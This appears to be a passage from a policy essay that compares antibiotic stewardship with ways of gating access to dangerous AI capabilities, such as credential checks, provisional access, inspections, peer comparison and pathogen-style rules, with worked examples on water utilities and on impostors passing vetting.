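Researchers have already designed several access systems. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes one for dual-use requests, such as a question about how antibodies recognise a virus. The developer sorts the model's outputs into categories by subject and risk, and chooses a credential for each. An identity check costing under $2 might unlock moderate-risk material, while high-risk material would require a biosafety certificate. Users without the credential get a refusal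 by default. The system makes it harder to split a harmful question into several innocent-looking ones, because those need a credential too. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, though nearly all of that burden would fall on biologists.

Differential access, an approach that policy researchers set out in 2025, gives people who defend computer systems priority access to AI models that can hack. The developer rates the model's hacking skill from 0 to 6. It also rates each defender on how much society depends on that defender and how well the defender could use and protect the model. The maker of a major operating system scores high on both. A water utility may be vital but have hardly any security staff, so the developer would give it extra help, or give the model to a security firm that protects the utility.

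*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts specialised biology models into four risk levels. Anyone could download a level 1 model, such as one that predicts whether two proteins will interact. A scientist would have to document a specific project to download a level 4 model, such as one trained on dangerous pathogens and laboratory tests of their variants. The required check drops by one level if the model stays on the host's computers, because the host can monitor use.

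*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the data that developers need to train such models. It describes five levels of data, with no restrictions on the lowest, which covers the vast majority of biological data. Some early evidence suggests that withholding data can limit what a model can do. One protein model became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training. Another model's predictions about human viruses improved when researchers gave it the virus sequences that its developers had left out. The rules would cover only new data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, argues that most of the data for future models doesn't exist yet and that trying to remove published data from the internet would probably be futile. She considers it an open question whether to restrict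 only data on human pathogens or a broader set.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers for all AI systems. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may download its deliberately limited models. Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks that tighten as the models get stronger. Tier 3 holds the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use and nobody may download. An independent body scores each system from 1 to 3 on capability ($T_C$), autonomy ($T_A$), the consequences of failure in its field ($T_D$), and its purpose and safety record ($T_S$). The highest score sets the tier:

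$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

A tutoring program that scored 1 on three measures but 3 on autonomy would therefore go into Tier 3.

The table shows which features of antibiotic control each design includes. In the last column, "well supported" means experience with both antibiotics and AI favours the feature. "Plausible" means evidence or a good argument supports the feature, but it depends on a condition that nobody has shown to hold for AI. "Untested" means nobody has measured the feature's effect in either field.

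| Feature | Verified credentials | Differential access | Biological tools | Biological data | Three tiers | Case for using it with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record at the point of supply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well supported |
| Inspection of every supplier | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Plausible |
| Gatekeeper who doesn't profit from approval | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Plausible |
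| Capabilities and users judged separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Plausible |
| Provisional access, then review | Partly | No | No | No | No | Plausible |
| Approval that expires | No | Yes | No | No | No | Untested |
| Comparison with peers | No | No | No | No | No | Plausible |
| Warning that users can override | No | No | No | No | No | Plausible |
| Reserved share for poorer users | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Untested |

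Large randomised trials have shown that prescribers order fewer antibiotics when they are compared with their peers or shown warnings they can override. None of the designs for gating access to AI includes either method. Their designers concentrate on keeping dangerous people out and pay less attention to how approved users behave.

### Records and inspection

Requiring records helps only if someone reads them. When pharmacies had to keep prescription records, antibiotic sales fell in Brazil and Mexico but not in Venezuela, where there is no sign that anyone inspected the records.

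An AI developer can automatically log every request, recording what the user did as well as what they were allowed to do. Anthropic's long-unnoticed gap with its contractors showed that the log needs to run separately from the safeguard, so that nobody can switch off both at once. Bloomfield and colleagues would add cryptographic signatures so that nobody can alter an entry undetected.

Inspection has to reach every supplier, or customers will go to one that nobody inspects. Inspections combined with training reduced illegal sales by pharmacies in Hanoi, and there are far fewer AI developers and cloud companies than pharmacies to inspect. Inspectors could also pose as customers, as researchers have done at pharmacies, by applying for access under a false story and sending a mix of dangerous and legitimate test requests. This would measure how often a developer admits people it should refuse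 and how often it blocks legitimate users.

No access design goes that far. Toh and Jain would have regulators audit what developers declare about their systems. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules to government-funded laboratories and to private ones, which many American biosafety rules don't cover. Inspection would also have to cover resellers and contractors.

### Gatekeepers who gain nothing from approval

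Doctors in the Beijing experiment prescribed far fewer unneeded antibiotics when they had nothing to gain from the sale. An AI developer that vets its own customers also earns money when it approves them. Unlike the Beijing doctors, it could suffer badly from a single wrong approval, so it might refuse too many people. Without figures on refusals, nobody can tell whether developers refuse too many people or too few.

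Bloomfield and colleagues would give decisions about access to a neutral body, separate from both the scientists and the agencies that fund them. An independent gatekeeper is most useful when the applicant competes with the developer, as some security firms do with Anthropic. The gatekeeper would have to earn the same fee whether it approves or refuses, and know enough about the model to judge the risk. It would also need some reason to care about the people it turns away, because it will be too strict if the public blames it for every attack by an approved user and never hears about the defenders it refused.

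### Ranking capabilities and judging users

WHO ranks antibiotics in groups and leaves the judgement about each patient to the doctor. Anthropic's tiers and most of the proposals also separate how dangerous a capability is from how trustworthy the user is. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for measuring what biology models refuse, would put some content off-limits to nearly everyone, limit some to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, and leave the rest open to all.

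The separation helps only if the checks on users predict who will misuse a model. Carter and Butchello recommend an institutional email address or similar evidence for users at the lowest restricted level, then a government ID or a video call along with signs of scientific work, and finally grant documents or a colleague who can confirm the project. These checks would stop a casual impostor, but it is unclear how much more the stricter ones achieve. Hospital approvers gave worse advice when doctors gave them wrong facts, which is a good reason to confirm credentials with their issuers.

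Credentials can also reflect wealth rather than honesty. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that common signs of legitimacy favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in developing countries. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than software, to judge the evidence. Human review would be fairer to a scientist at a new institute with no publications, but it is slower and less consistent.

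### A water utility with a suspected flaw

Whether the check comes before or after access makes a big difference to a small organisation. According to Microsoft, more than 97% of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and many have very few computer or security staff. Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* reports that attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in the last week of July.

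Suppose a utility with a two-person security team suspects a flaw in the software that controls its pumps remotely. If an attacker could use the flaw, the utility would have to disconnect the software and send staff to run the pumps by hand. That is expensive, so the team wants proof first. An engineer asks Claude to write a test attack, and the classifier blocks the request.

If approval comes first, the utility applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access. It has to show that it is listed in its industry's registry, name its testing team, and supply evidence of the team's skill, such as a certificate or an earlier test report. A two-person team may have no such evidence. Anthropic advises organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply instead. A decision would probably take two weeks or more. Anthropic grants Defense Access to applicants who qualify while they wait.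 That tier covers checking suspected flaws, so it may be enough, but the classifier might treat a working attack as Red Team work and block it again.

Granting the lower tier early is a limited form of provisional access. In a fuller version, software might find the utility in the public registry and confirm the application through a phone number listed there. Within an hour, the engineer would get three days of access. The model would test the flaw on an isolated copy of the pump software, and the engineer would receive only a verdict and a suggested repair. The next morning, a reviewer would read the record and extend, narrow or end the access. Bloomfield and colleagues propose similar limits on what users receive when they work with dangerous data. Scientists would send their programs to a protected computer, and only checked results would leave it.

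| | Approval first | Provisional access with review |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Two weeks or more | About an hour |
| Information gathered | Identity, credentials and stated purpose | Identity, then a record of what the team actually did |
| Chance of misuse | Fewer impostors get in, but they may stay until someone notices | More impostors get in, but for a short time and with limited results |

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 applications, five come from criminals posing as utilities. Careful approval stops four of them, and the quick check stops three. Each genuine utility has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of an attack through its flaw, and fixes the flaw as soon as it has proof. A two-week wait for careful approval then leads to $995 \times 14 \times 0.0001$, or about 1.4 attacks. Provisional access after the quick check prevents those attacks but lets in one more criminal.

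That exchange would be bad if the criminal left with a working attack on fifty other utilities, but probably good if the criminal learned only that the flaw was real. The daily risk may be much higher than 1 in 10,000 once a flaw becomes public. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a warning from the water industry's security information centre, puts the time between a flaw's discovery and its use as a weapon at hours.

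Hospitals and AI developers face a similar trade-off between approving use in advance and reviewing it afterward. But a doctor can stop a course of antibiotics, whereas nobody can take back an attack program once the user has it. Provisional access, granted before the review is finished, therefore suits capabilities that can't do much harm in the first few hours, or tests that keep the dangerous output away from the user. It would be a poor choice for requests for help making a pathogen more contagious.

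The case for fast access is stronger in emergencies. An open letter described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) calls on AI companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major cyber incidents, along with funding, training and practical support. One hospital similarly let doctors give the first dose of a restricted antibiotic at night without approval.

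### Approval that expires

A hospital's approval to use an antibiotic can go out of date when new test results arrive. Approval to use an AI model can also go out of date, for example when a company is sold or an engineer moves to a job that doesn't need the model.

Under differential access, users might have to periodically prove they are still eligible, or lose access when they finish a job such as repairing a named program. Anthropic makes some access keys expire after a week but gives no end date for the approval itself. OpenAI returns individual members to ordinary access if they don't set up a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey rule protects against stolen accounts but doesn't check whether the member still needs the model.

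An expiry date on access is useful only if the reviewer checks how the user has behaved since the last decision. If renewal only requires resubmitting the same certificate, it adds work and little safety. With 10,000 approved users and half an hour for each renewal, annual checks would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time reviewers. Monthly checks would take about 35 reviewers. A developer could reasonably renew Defense Access once a year and grant access to the most dangerous capabilities for a single project only.

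### Comparisons with peers and warnings

A letter comparing English medical practices with their neighbours slightly reduced antibiotic prescribing. A developer could send its approved users similar reports comparing the share of confirmed flaws each has repaired, since a higher share is clearly good. The number of requests would be the wrong measure, because a utility that makes more requests than its neighbours may simply be testing its systems more carefully.

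To send peer reports, the developer would need enough similar organisations for a fair comparison, and would have to leave out details that could reveal which one had the worst record. It would also have to check independently that organisations had fixed their problems, because some Korean doctors seem to have improved their published prescribing rates by recording a different diagnosis. Peer reports could improve the habits of honest users but would have no effect on criminals.

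Overridable warnings would also work mainly on honest users. The INSPIRE prompts reduced broad-spectrum prescribing even though doctors could override them. AI classifiers usually block a request outright. Anthropic (2026) told an approved user by email that people who think a block was a mistake can appeal by submitting a form, which staff will review. Unlike an overridable warning, this appeal makes users wait for an answer before they can continue their work.

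A warning would tell the engineer at the water utility that her request looked like an attack on a live system. She could write that she was testing an isolated copy with the plant manager's permission, and continue. A reviewer would later check a sample of these reasons against the records. Without that check, writing a reason could become a formality, as prescriptions may have become in some doctors' offices next to Mexican pharmacies.

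The doctors in the INSPIRE trials wanted to treat their patients well, so better information changed what they did. A criminal would type a false reason and continue, much as the hacker in Addis Ababa did. Developers should therefore offer overrides only to verified users, record their names with the reasons they give, and never allow overrides for the worst categories of request. The INSPIRE trials don't show how much recording a reason adds.

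### A reserved share for small organisations

India overuses antibiotics, yet most of its patients with carbapenem-resistant infections probably go without a suitable one. Access to AI could become just as uneven. If a developer reviews applications in the order they arrive, large companies with staff to fill in the forms will get access first. A developer with time for 100 reviews a week could reserve 20 for small utilities, clinics and schools, and give any unused slots to other applicants.

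Security Arsenal's *OpenAI Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion to subsidise models, training and technical support for water utilities and similar organisations. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a secure computing platform so that small laboratories can comply with their data rules. These subsidies don't guarantee anyone a place in the queue.

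A reserved place also has little value to a utility with nobody to use it, just as a cheaper drug doesn't help a patient whom nobody has diagnosed. Small utilities may get more from an intermediary. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes a new group that connects rural utilities with security resources. A group like this with vetted access could test the same pump software for hundreds of utilities and send each a finished report, though someone would still have to pay for the repairs.

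### Privacy and power over access

Nearly all of these features require the developer to know who its users are and what they ask. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. India's antibiotic register shows that a named person bought a particular drug, but an AI developer's records may contain a scientist's entire research plan. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

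Developers can make monitoring less intrusive. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns, such as a sudden surge in downloads or a login from an unexpected country, without reading the content. This could reveal a stolen account, but it couldn't distinguish an engineer testing her own pumps from one attacking somebody else's. Someone probably has to be able to read the requests when the work is most dangerous. For ordinary defensive work, the developer could let staff open records only after an alert and delete them after a fixed period.

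The objection about power is harder to answer, because whoever controls access can decide which companies and countries get to defend themselves. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified individuals, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that makers of industrial control systems, which run water pumps and power plants, were frustrated that Anthropic had left them out at first. OpenAI's approach was broader, but eight of the 17 organisations it named as early supporters were banks or investment companies, and none was a utility.

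Moving the decision to an independent body would remove the developer's commercial interest from it, but could give a government more control. After the US order against Anthropic's newest models in June, The Jerusalem Post warned businesses that a capability they depend on "can vanish overnight". Toh and Jain concede that restricting the strongest models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They think broad access to Tier 2, and some Tier 3 access for vetted researchers and auditors, would reduce that concentration but not eliminate it.

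Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would limit the gatekeeper's power. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend all three because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal. Anthropic publishes criteria and target times, but it decides on repeat applications itself. Applicants could instead choose among several independent assessors, so that no single one could shut them out. But those assessors would compete for applicants, and the strictest would lose business, as conscientious pharmacists do in Vietnam. A separate appeals body would avoid that problem.

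## Where the comparison with antibiotics breaks down

Antibiotic controls mostly try to change the behaviour of people who mean no harm, and resistance comes from millions of their decisions. If a country cuts its antibiotic use by 30%, it removes roughly 30% of the selection pressure, though resistance may barely fall, as in London and Kronoberg. A rule that many pharmacies ignore can still be worth having, whereas a restriction on an AI model may fail if someone who wants help starting an epidemic deceives the gatekeeper once.

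### When one success is enough

Suppose 20 malicious people apply for access to a model, and each has a 10% chance of approval. If $p$ is each applicant's chance and $n$ is the number of applicants, the chance that at least one gets in is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which comes to 88%. Halving each applicant's chance lowers it only to 64%. To bring it down to 10%, the developer would have to cut each applicant's chance to about 0.5%, a twentieth of what it was.

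This assumes the attempts are independent and the odds are equal. If all 20 impostors relied on the same forged certificate, the developer would either stop them all or let them all in, and the chance that at least one got in would be 10%. Unequal odds raise that chance. With two skilled impostors who each have an 80% chance and 18 clumsy ones who each have about 2%, the average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one gets in is 97%.

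Nobody knows how many such applicants there are. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it is technically hard, and that many people would try it if the means were widely available. But most life scientists in a Swiss project rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats, according to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*. If there are two applicants instead of 20, the chance that at least one gets in is 19%, and halving each applicant's chance lowers it to just under 10%.

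An approved attacker may still fail, so the last column of this table assumes that only one in 100 could cause a catastrophe.

| Each applicant's chance of approval | At least one of 20 gets in | At least one of 20 causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 2% |
| 5% | 64% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.1% |

If the remaining steps are that hard, halving each applicant's chance of approval does halve the danger, much as halving antibiotic use halves the selection pressure. An imperfect gate is nearly useless only where access to the model is almost all an attacker lacks. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological attacks, finds that the hardest step is the main limit on attackers, and that as the number of steps falls, weaker attackers, who are far more numerous, quickly become the more likely culprits. Gating therefore matters most for a capability that would remove the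 hardest step.

For such a capability, the modest improvements that were worthwhile with antibiotics, such as the letter to English doctors, would achieve very little. A developer would need several checks. If three independent checks each miss 10% of impostors, only 0.1% pass all three, and the chance that at least one of 20 impostors gets in falls to 2%. But if each check also turns away 5% of honest applicants, together they turn away 14%. The checks are also unlikely to be fully independent, since the same false documents might pass all three.

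Having several developers makes the problem worse. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguishes systems whose safety depends on total effort from systems that are only as safe as their weakest link. Adding participants tends to make a total-effort system safer and a weakest-link system less safe. An attacker who can apply to five developers needs approval from only the most lenient one, so adding a sixth can't reduce the risk and may increase it.

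Varian also shows that in a weakest-link system, making one party compensate the others for every failure is not enough, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. Making parties pay only when they fall below a set standard of care works better. For AI, that would mean a minimum standard of vetting for every developer, which would cost small developers the most and be hard to impose on foreign ones.

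Ordinary cybercrime is more like antibiotic resistance, because the harm is spread over many small attacks. Suppose 1,000 criminals would each do $50,000 of damage with a restricted model. A gate that stops half of them is well worth having, because it prevents $25 million of damage, or about $17 million if a third of those it stops find an equally good model elsewhere. A cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid is more like the epidemic.

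### Applicants who set out to deceive

A patient may exaggerate a sore throat, and a doctor may give an approver the wrong laboratory result, but neither is likely to set up a fake company to get antibiotics. To test how the United States licenses radioactive materials, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, created three fictitious companies, rented an empty space for each and applied for licences. In two cases, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the officials who visited the premises asked enough questions to stop the application. In the third, the official accepted the company's assurances and GAO got a licence. It then arranged several purchases that together made a larger and more dangerous quantity.

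Investigators for GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) forged licences rather than applying for them. They used the forgeries to buy radioactive material from two sellers, then refused the deliveries so that the material was returned safely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that the investigators had copied the licences from images on the internet, and that a third order failed because someone spotted the forgery.

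Lies like these defeat any control that relies on the applicant's own account, such as approval by phone or a warning that users can override by typing a reason. One well-known fix is an in-person visit, which American regulators have had to make to every unknown applicant for these materials since 2019. Another is for sellers to ask the regulator whether a licence is real, which could catch forgeries. GAO recommended making this check compulsory, but the commissioners could not agree on a rule, and GAO found in March 2026 that they had taken no further action.

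*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which sets out the differential-access approach, suggests that AI developers examine an applicant's legal status and internal controls and run background checks on named staff. For the riskiest models, it suggests allowing access only from secured terminals in controlled buildings. If a reviewer visited each applicant and each visit took two working days including travel, 10,000 organisations would keep about 90 reviewers busy for a year. A developer could do this for a few hundred organisations in its top tier, but a small water utility would probably have to accept lower-tier access.

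Visits also wouldn't stop someone from dividing a project among several developers, as GAO divided its purchases among sellers. To catch that, developers would have to compare records of their customers' work, which many customers would want to keep confidential.

### No test for intent

Hospital reviewers could correct so many prescriptions on the third day because they had laboratory results by then. No test shows what a person means to do with an attack program, and the request itself doesn't show this either, as Wybitul points out. Doctors often prescribe without a laboratory result too, but they can at least examine the patient.

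In security work, a developer can check whether an applicant controls the system it wants to attack, which comes close to testing need. For example, it could ask a utility to place a unique code on its own network, which an outsider could do only after breaking in. This check would take little effort, but it would exclude independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software and find many of the important ones. Biology has no similar test, because confirming that a scientist runs a laboratory doesn't show what they will do in it.

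### No licence to lose

Prescription rules leave most decisions to doctors, who have legal duties and can lose the right to practise. Chinese hospitals could take away a doctor's right to prescribe antibiotics. By contrast, security researchers generally need no licence to work, and someone banned by one AI developer can apply to another. Licensing doesn't guarantee good conduct, since the Korean and Chinese doctors who prescribed for profit were licensed, but it lets a regulator threaten to take the licence away.

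In biology, official guidance relies heavily on conscience. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists at a large research institution, notes that under American and international guidance they are expected to practise a "culture of responsibility", which includes following the rules when unsupervised. Institutions don't always spell out what this means. Participants in the Swiss project reported that only one of the more than 30 academic institutes represented had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour, though the institutes did follow strict laboratory safety rules.

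Developers could partly replace a licence by sharing a list of people they have banned. Losing access everywhere would be a serious penalty for a security professional, and a serious injustice if the ban were a mistake. OpenAI has already removed legitimate users because of an error in its own checks, so a shared list would need an appeals process independent of the developers. Developers could also hold employers responsible, as OpenAI does in biology, but that leaves out people who work alone.

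### Copies and substitutes

An antibiotic is gone once the patient has swallowed it, so a pharmacist who illegally sells ten courses can supply only ten people. An attack program that a model writes for one approved user can reach thousands of others, and so can the model itself if someone steals or publishes its weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that digital files are far harder to account for than the material for nuclear weapons.

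Resistant bacteria copy themselves too, and one unlucky course of treatment could produce a strain that spreads around the world. But such a strain usually takes months or years to spread, and doctors may have other drugs that still work.

Controls on quantity don't work for AI answers because the answers can be copied. Officials can learn a good deal from how many doses of a Reserve drug a hospital buys, but they can learn little about how far answers will spread from how many requests a user makes. Giving users only a verdict or a repair, as in the water utility example, would keep the dangerous output from spreading, but a professional tester may need to check or adapt the full result.

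Restricting access to an AI model also protects for a much shorter time. Careful use can keep an antibiotic working for decades, while a restricted model may have an open-weight equivalent within months. The closest evidence on the benefit of such a short delay comes from illegal drugs, whose makers also look for a way around every restriction.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 US government operation that cut off a supply of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions dropped by half. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly recovered within 18 months. The operation still spared many people a stay in hospital, so a delay of that length can be valuable even if everyone knows it will end.

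Most restrictions on these chemicals have achieved less. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray) reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures and judged 14 of the measures effective, for periods from a few months to seven years. The others covered chemicals that drug makers didn't use, targeted small producers, or failed because suppliers switched to new sources and routes.

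One study found that after American states restricted cold medicines containing an ingredient used to make methamphetamine, police seized 36% fewer illegal laboratories, but the price and consumption of methamphetamine didn't change. Another study estimated that imports from Mexico offset 62% to 83% of the laws' effect on price. Counting only laboratories would have made the laws look like a great success.

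One of the longest-lasting effects came after regulators restricted a substitute. Cocaine producers need a chemical such as potassium permanganate, which the United States had controlled since 1989. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of a close substitute, sodium permanganate, surged. After the government restricted it too in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled, and the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by about a third. Use had hardly recovered eight years later. Other events may have contributed, but heroin and marijuana use didn't change at the same time.

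The AI equivalent would be to hold back the most dangerous open-weight models, which would also keep them from honest users. It would work only if the countries where companies build such models agreed. Regulators could act on sodium permanganate after it was already on sale because each new supply has to come from a factory, but they would have to act on model weights before the first download.

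### Measuring whether controls work

Antibiotic policy also has better feedback than AI policy. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023), a study for the research group AI Impacts, compares early efforts against resistance with efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. In the 1940s, scientists could make bacteria resistant in the laboratory, observe the mechanism, and track individual strains as they spread. Stewart concludes that both the feedback and the scientific agreement were much stronger than they are for AI.

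Even so, feedback on policy was slow. Britain allowed farmers to put antibiotics in animal feed in 1953, and an official report recommended a partial ban only in 1969. Stewart found no study from before 1957 of how common resistant strains were outside hospitals. Policymakers could tolerate these delays because resistance grew gradually, which gave them time to correct mistakes, but a single catastrophic attack would not give them that time.

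Stewart was writing mainly about AI systems more intelligent than people, which nobody could study because none existed. Researchers can study misuse of present models, and they have made progress since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute now tests models on simulated attacks, and developers report some of the misuse they detect. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the European Union has introduced incident reporting for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but it partly exempts openly released models. The paper finds no binding system anywhere for verifying who gets access to models.

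Laboratory feedback has improved a great deal, but feedback from the field is still very weak. Health officials can count resistant infections before and after a rule takes effect, but nobody publishes counts of attacks broken down by the AI model used. Researchers therefore cannot run an interrupted time series like the one for Brazil's prescription law.

Governments could require victims and developers to report incidents in a common format, and developers could publish how many applicants they refuse. Some victims would resist because reports can expose their weaknesses. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines would leave no record with a developer, so the incident count would be too low in the cases that gating can't reach. The US government has not solved a similar problem with illegal drugs. Brookings (2024) criticizes the government for making little effort to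 collect systematic data on drug markets, even though drug enforcement is an attempt to regulate them.

Even perfect reporting of catastrophes would do little to show whether a gate works, because they are rare. Suppose a gate lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without one is 82% without the gate and 90% with it, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the gate worked. Developers would have to judge it by more frequent events, such as how many fake applicants get through in tests like GAO's.

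### Dangerous pathogens as a model

For rare and deliberate misuse, the rules on dangerous pathogens are a better model than antibiotic stewardship. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and other severe diseases. A laboratory must register, each person who handles the organisms must pass an FBI records check, and every transfer needs advance approval. The laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or accidental release. At the end of 2024 the programme covered 230 institutions and 8,902 approved people. Officials carried out 196 inspections and barred 18 people that year. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses, but eight of the losses turned out to be record-keeping errors and the ninth was recovered, according to the programme's summary.

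This system was designed on the assumption that people may lie, and it has features that AI programmes lack, including published refusals and inspections by someone other than the supplier. But a records check can't detect a person with a clean record and bad intentions. The only large misuse of research that the Swiss scientists could name was the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI blamed on a scientist at an army laboratory who worked with anthrax as part of his job.

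The rules are also expensive. Casman, Dias and colleagues found that the cost of each published paper on anthrax and Ebola rose roughly two- to fivefold after Congress tightened the law in 2001 and 2002 (CMU Portugal, *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*). For anthrax, the number of papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3 (The Scientist, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). The rules probably caused only part of this, because funding grew rapidly after the anthrax letters, and some of the new money would have gone into buildings and equipment or into projects that took years to publish. The total number of papers and researchers still went up.

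A burden like that may be acceptable for a few hundred laboratories, but it would be ruinous for the hundreds of thousands of organisations that, by Anthropic's estimate, need AI tools to defend their software. Pathogen-style rules therefore suit only the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a virus more contagious. Controlled drugs are a less useful model for vetting users but a better guide to what happens when determined people look for substitutes.

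Another advantage of pathogen rules is that they control a physical object that an attacker needs whichever model gives the advice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, limiting what AI systems can buy by themselves, and requiring a person to approve every high-risk experiment. DNA screening also has gaps, because an attacker can split an order among several companies or use AI to redesign the sequence so that screening software doesn't recognise it.
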